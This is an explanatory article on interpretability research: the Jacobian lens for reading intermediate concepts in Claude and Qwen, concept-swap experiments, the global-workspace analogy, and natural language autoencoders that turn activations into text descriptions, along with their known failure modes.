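Here ∂f/∂h is the Jacobian, a table of slopes. The entry in row i and column j is how fast the i-th number in f changes with the j-th number in h. These slopes depend on the prompt, so the team averages them over many prompts and over all pairs of positions with t′ ≥ t:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

To read an activation, the lens multiplies it by this matrix and then applies the model's usual last steps:

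lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J(ℓ) h))

W_U is the unembedding, and norm is the rescaling applied before it. Sorting the results gives a list of words. In the basketball example, J would be a matrix that swaps the two numbers, turning (0, 3) into (3, 0), whose dot product with the unembedding row is 3. If J leaves every activation unchanged, the formula gives the logit lens.

The average matters because a direction can affect a word's score in one context for reasons that don't apply in others. Suppose pushing along one direction raises the score of "basketball" by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4 in three contexts. Pushing along another direction raises it by 1.2 in the first context and lowers it by 0.7 and 0.5 in the other two. The averages are 0.4 and 0, so only the first direction makes the model more likely to say "basketball" in general.

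Each row of W_U J(ℓ) is a direction for one token, called its J-lens vector. The method requires no labels. The team averaged over 1,000 128-token passages, but 10 passages were enough to get better results than the logit lens and the tuned lens.

The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda explains in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* why slopes may work better than a trained map. A trained map learns what usually follows an activation. If "basketball" in a middle layer often leads the model to compute "stadium" later, the map may output "stadium" before the model has computed it. A slope measures the response to a change too small to set off that further processing. Nanda also says that most of the J-lens's measured advantage over the logit lens comes from including later tokens. For example, "basketball" is unlikely to come immediately after "Jordan", but it may well come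 up soon.

The Anthropic team compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts, each with a known concept that the model should compute but not output. The J-lens ranked these concepts higher than the other two lenses did in all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was small for two-step facts. It was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next word, but that doesn't matter for finding intermediate results.

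### What the lens lists in Claude

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the readouts are meaningful from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth. Before that, no words stand out. Within that range, a few words do, and they often stay at the top of the list over several neighbouring tokens. After 92%, the lens mostly lists the next word of the output. The evidence for the 38% boundary doesn't come only from the lens, since the activations for blends of two country names also begin to switch sharply at about that depth.

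The clearest example of intermediate results comes from arithmetic. The team gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it answers correctly with 49. At the last token, 21 was the first of the results to reach the top of the list, about 71% of the way through the layers. 42 followed about 8 percentage points later, and 49 reached the top only in the final layers. Neither 21 nor 42 appears in the prompt or the answer. The team read 25 evenly spaced layers, so the 8-point gap spans only about two readings, but patching experiments showed that the numbers affect the answer at the same depths.

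Models can also do such a calculation while writing something else. When the team asked Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". Over many such trials, the target concept almost never appeared unless the team told the model to think about it, so the lens doesn't produce these words by chance.

### Swapping one concept for another

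A list of words is still only evidence of information. To test for use, the team exchanged one concept for another. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens lists "spider" in the middle layers. The swap has three steps:

1. Take the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant".
2. Measure how much of each the activation contains, allowing for any overlap between the two vectors.
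3. Exchange the two amounts and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

If the vectors were (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the swap would change an activation of (4, 1, 7) to (1, 4, 7). Making the swap at every token position changed the model's answer from 8 to 6, the number of legs on an ant.

The team repeated this with 50 two-step prompts, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer that fits the replacement became the most likely answer in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. As with the edited Othello boards, the output follows the specific false value the researchers introduced.

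The model seems to use "spider" before it has worked out the number of legs. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping "8" and "6" directly, by about 17% of the model's depth. If the "spider" vector worked only because it contained some of the answer "8", both swaps should work in the same layers.

If many later components use the same pattern, one swap should work for different questions. Swapping France's pattern for China's made the model give China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. But across countries, months, animals and number words, the swap succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. Countries worked best and number words worst. Most failures occurred where the original concept was weak in the lens before the swap, so either the model didn't use the concept there or the J-lens vector didn't capture the direction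 it used.

### The part of a concept that is linked to words

A language model has more tokens in its vocabulary than numbers in an activation, so adding up enough J-lens vectors can reproduce any activation. The J-space is therefore limited to activations that are the sum of a few J-lens vectors, usually up to 25, each with a positive weight. The part of a typical activation that fits such a sum accounts for less than 10% of the variance.

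The next experiment tested whether this small part has most of the effect on the model's answers. The team built a vector for each intermediate concept without using the lens. For China, for example, they averaged activations over prompts that imply China through different clues, then subtracted the average over all concepts. They then split each vector into a word-linked part, made of 25 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The word-linked part accounted for only about 10 to 15% of the vector's variance. The table shows how often swapping each part changed the answer as intended across 90 two-step prompts.

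| What the team swapped | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors for the two words | 60% |
| The word-linked part of the averaged vector | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the word-linked part held at its original value | 6% |

The last row suggests that later layers derive the new concept from the remainder and write that concept in the word-linked format, which then changes the answer. When the team prevented this, most of the remainder's effect disappeared.

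This result is partly built into the method, since J-lens vectors are by definition directions that affect the output. It isn't trivial, though, because the definition concerns saying "China", while the test concerns answers such as a capital or a currency. The size of the remainder is less surprising than it looks, because an average over prompts about China also contains whatever else those prompts have in common. Also, holding the word-linked part fixed leaves it at "China" while the remainder changes to "France". The 6% shows that the word-linked part has more influence on the answer when the two conflict, but it doesn't rule out that the remainder can affect the answer by another route.

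A similar test measured what the model can report. The team asked the model to think of an item in some category and name it, and swapped in a different item by changing either the word-linked part of the activation or the remainder. The swapped-in item was among the model's top five words in 59% of trials when they changed the word-linked part, and in 5% when they changed the remainder. In this test the team scaled both changes to the same size, so the difference doesn't come from one change being stronger.

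### Why fluent Spanish survives a swap

The J-space doesn't control everything the model does with a concept. Researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model processed a question about it.

| Task | Normal answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
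| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a French sentence interrupts it | Yes | Yes |

The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often for all these kinds of tasks, but changing it affected only the first three. The model must therefore use other information about the language to continue the text. This makes sense because predicting the next Spanish word is routine and can rely directly on the preceding words and grammar. Looking up a currency is a less predictable use of the language, so it requires the concept in a format that many components can read.

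One weakness is that the swap left the Spanish passage itself unchanged, and a continuation may have more clues to draw on than a one-word answer. A second experiment avoids this by changing every position. The model had to continue a text with lines of a fixed width, which requires counting characters. The lens listed no numbers during this task, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the team asked for the width instead, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The swap could hardly have affected the line breaks, since the lens showed no numbers to exchange, but the experiment does show that the model can count characters without using the format the lens reads.

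The team also removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position, except those for words the model was about to output. The strongest version of this ablation reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero. It hardly affected performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification or finding answers in a passage. Performance on mathematics problems fell less when the model wrote out its steps, probably because the written text then contained the intermediate results. The team describes the largely unaffected tasks as automatic and the others as flexible, but says it can't predict which kind a new task will be.

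### What the lens misses

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it can only name concepts that fit into one token. "Prompt injection", for example, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to combine them. A concept without a suitable word may not appear at all. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes work on extending the method to longer expressions.

The list also doesn't show how the concepts relate. It would contain "linguist" and "chef" whether the linguist sees the chef or the chef sees the linguist. Several words can also stand for one concept. After Sonnet 4.5 read only "shark", the lens also listed "whale", "fish" and "submarine", which together probably represent something like "sea creatures". When the model read a series of unrelated words, about six of them were present at any one time across all the layers, but only one or two in a single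 layer. A typical activation contains about 25 active J-lens vectors, so it probably contains far fewer than 25 separate ideas.

Some readouts make no sense, and the team doesn't know whether these are noise or concepts that people fail to recognise. Nanda also expects many false positives and would like data on how common they are. For a prompt of 100 tokens, the top ten words at each position in each of 25 layers come to 25,000, so someone looking for signs of suspicion or fear will probably find a few. One way to limit false positives is to choose the words and positions beforehand and count how often the same words appear for comparable prompts where they shouldn't.

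The early layers are the hardest to interpret. The lens detects almost nothing in the first third of the model, either because no representations there have this format yet or because the lens fails to detect them.

### What an average of slopes measures

A mathematical analysis from August 2026 makes the second explanation more plausible. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, compare the average slope with the slope of the best straight-line fit. For a normally distributed input, the two are exactly equal, even if the function is curved:

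average of f′(h) = Cov(f(h), h) / Var(h)

If h is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the function f(h) = h³ has slope 3h², which averages 3. The best-fitting line also has a slope of 3, because the average of h⁴ is 3. If h is instead spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average slope is 1 but the best-fitting line has a slope of 0.6. By this account, the J-lens approximates the best linear prediction of the model's future final activations, and it gets worse if activations aren't normally distributed or the remaining layers compute a strongly curved function.

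In Qwen3-8B, both sources of error were largest in the early layers and shrank towards the output. The lens should therefore fail in the early layers whether or not they contain concepts that the model could name.

The equality doesn't rule out Nanda's explanation that slopes work better because they differ from a fitted map. Yan and colleagues treat the future output as a function of one activation, but in a transformer it also depends on activations at other positions, which correlate with that one. A fitted map would partly reflect the effects of those other activations, while a slope measures only the effect of changing the one activation. The two can therefore differ even when activations are normally distributed.

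In the same analysis, a small share of position pairs accounted for most of the strength of the Jacobians. In some of these pairs, a position affects its own next token. Others involve a few positions that influence, or are influenced by, many others. Using only the strongest 20% of pairs made the right intermediate concepts appear at about 22 combinations of layer and position per prompt instead of 19. The gain was largest for prompts in several languages, and there was no gain for two-step facts.

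*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) finds that the lens favours features that change slowly and affect the output. This makes the lens useful for finding lasting concepts, but the persistence of words in the lens over neighbouring tokens is less informative, because the method partly selects for it.

### The replication on Qwen

Nanda and two junior researchers repeated many of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, with a lens built from 25 stretches of text.

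| Experiment | Result in Qwen |
|---|---|
| Swapping the concept the model is asked to name | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind on instruction | Moderate success |
| Blocks of similar layers | Present, but less distinct than in Claude |
| Concepts shared between languages, and misspelt words | Replicated |
| Two-step facts | Swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept |
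| Planned rhymes and arithmetic | Not replicated |

The result for two-step facts matters most because it removes the main evidence that the model uses an intermediate step. Nanda suggests that the facts Qwen could manage were too easy. "France" and "Paris" may share a component for anything French, which the model can combine with "capital city" without first identifying the country. Swapping "France" would then work because it partly swaps "Paris". In Claude, the earlier effect of the intermediate swap is evidence against this explanation, but there is no such evidence in Qwen. The failures with rhymes and arithmetic could come from mistakes in the replication or from a weaker model.

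Nanda nevertheless thinks there is good evidence that a "working memory" for intermediate results exists, and the swaps in Claude are varied enough that it is hard to explain them all another way. The evidence for the detailed structure of this memory comes mostly from one company's models, whose weights outsiders can't examine.

Qwen's vocabulary contains single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean". In the Qwen study, these tokens appeared in the lens after puns, lines of poetry and other ambiguous sentences, a result the English examples couldn't show. Steering against them made the model less likely to recognise a pun and more likely to respond to it literally. Nanda calls these results preliminary, and some of the effect could come from steering damaging the model in general. The results still suggest that the vocabulary determines much of what the lens can show.

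### Whether this is a workspace

Anthropic's paper compares the J-space to the global workspace described in a theory of conscious access in the brain. According to the theory, many specialised processes work separately and without awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that they can all read. The paper claims only that the J-space has some of the same functions, and it takes no position on whether Claude experiences anything.

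Some of the evidence for sharing comes from the model's weights. In the middle layers, the next MLP block amplifies J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. A small set of attention heads also copies them between positions. Removing the 1% of heads that do this most clearly reduced the rate at which the model could report an injected concept from 54% to 9%. The model's most likely next word changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% after removing random heads.

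Anthropic invited comments on the paper from the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, whose work on the theory inspired much of it, according to Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) see close parallels, in that the contents of the J-space are available for report, limited in number and useful for many tasks, while routine processing happens elsewhere.

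Dehaene and Naccache also list differences between Claude and the brain. Information enters the brain's workspace abruptly, which they consider only partly demonstrated in Claude. The brain keeps a thought active through loops between regions, whereas a transformer processes each token in one pass and can carry a thought further only by going through more layers or writing more tokens. Claude also has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations, so they expect any sense of self to be very different from a human one.

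Their suggestions led to two new experiments. In people, linking two events across a gap in time seems to require awareness. The team therefore gave Claude sequences in which the first word, such as "violin", determines the last, such as "river", and varied the number of words between them. In preliminary results, removing the J-space made Claude worse at predicting the last word when the gap was long, but not when the two words were adjacent.

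The other experiment gave the model a description of a trip with croissants and the Louvre, and asked it to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing "France" from the earlier part of the middle layers barely affected how well the model named the implied country, but when asked for a different one, it wrongly said "France" about five times as often. Removing "France" from the later part made the model less likely to say it under either instruction. The same word can therefore have different functions at different depths, which a readout alone wouldn't reveal.

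These experiments are the best argument for the comparison, because the idea for them came from the theory before anyone knew the results. But Dehaene and Naccache developed the theory, and they also argue that explaining how conscious information is processed will eventually dissolve the question of subjective experience. Many philosophers would reject that claim. Nanda declines to judge the comparison and says the paper did little to change his view on whether models are conscious. A "working memory" shared by many components would explain most of the results without any claim about consciousness.

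### Turning an activation into a paragraph

A list of single words can't express "the user is probably a native Russian speaker". Natural language autoencoders produce whole descriptions instead. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced them in May 2026, and a researcher named Slava Chalnev independently developed a similar method. Like a sparse autoencoder, the system compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed version is text:

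1. The verbalizer, a copy of the model under study, receives the activation in place of one token's embedding and writes a description.
2. The reconstructor, a copy of the same model cut off at the layer in question, reads only the description and produces an activation.
3. The squared distance between the original and the reconstructed activation measures the error.
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the error, and uses reinforcement learning to make the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that lead to small errors.

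At first, the verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer activation as input, so the team began by training both parts on summaries of the text that led to each activation. This training is probably why the finished descriptions often read like guesses about that text. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model keeps the descriptions readable.

The score is the fraction of variance explained, calculated with the same formula as R² for a probe. It was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the preparation and 0.6 to 0.8 after full training.

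The team used a rhyme to test whether descriptions relate to behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet about someone who "saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in that description, then ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor to get two activations. They rescaled the difference between these to a chosen strength and added it to the model's own activation. The model switched to "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

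This shows that editing a description can produce a useful steering vector. It is weaker evidence that the model had planned "rabbit", because a strong enough push towards "mouse" might change the rhyme even if the model had no plan.

### Why a false description can reconstruct well

Suppose the verbalizer writes "a speech by Henry VIII" for every passage about the Tudors, whoever is speaking. The reconstructor can learn that this phrase goes with Tudor passages and produce a suitable activation. The reconstruction score is then high even though most of the descriptions are false. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the general objection that reconstruction rewards text that identifies an activation, whether or not the text describes it correctly.

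Fraser-Taliente and colleagues observed this kind of error. When a text mentioned a historical dynasty, a description might name a king who didn't appear in the text. The general theme was usually right even when the details were wrong.

A description can also score well and still omit something important. If the word-linked part of an activation accounts for less than 10% of its variance, but multi-step reasoning relies heavily on it, a description could miss that part entirely and still explain 80% of the variance.

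More training doesn't necessarily improve the descriptions. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that as training went on, descriptions became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also contained more unsupported details. They reduced this problem by training for descriptions that convey a range of possible activations instead of a single one. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether descriptions reveal that a misleading hint had influenced a model or that the model had made something up. Results on all their tests improved early in training, but some later got worse.

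### Checking a description

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim in a description separately, because one description can mix true and false claims. Claims about the input are the easiest to check, since anyone can see whether the input mentions a king. But a mismatch with the input doesn't prove a claim false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives the example of a description about dogs when the input is a baking recipe. The description is very unlikely to be right, but the model could in principle have computed something about dogs, so the post calls such claims implausible rather than false.

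Claims about what a model suspects or intends are harder to check, because the input doesn't contain the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust themes more than details, and they give more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, which they found more likely to be true. But the repetitions aren't independent evidence, because neighbouring activations are similar and the same verbalizer describes them all.

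Other methods provide better checks. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions suggested that the model took the user to be a Russian speaker even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when the team replaced "vodka" with "champagne", which is evidence that the word was not the cause. The descriptions also led the team to look at the training data, where they found prompts that had been translated into English paired with answers still in the original language. These mismatched pairs explain the behaviour without relying on the descriptions.

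Anthropic has used natural language autoencoders and the J-lens in safety audits to look for things a model takes into account but doesn't write down. Nanda expects the J-lens to be more useful in such audits for suggesting explanations than for confirming them. The same seems true of the autoencoders.

A description is easier to test when it is narrow enough for a claim sheet. For example, "The model thinks the user is Russian" could be narrowed to the claim that one direction, at one layer and at the end of the user's message, represents the user's first language. Researchers could then build that direction from other conversations, without using the autoencoder, and use it to change Russian to Spanish in the activations. If the claim is right, the model should answer in Spanish, while a random change of the same size should not affect the answer's language.
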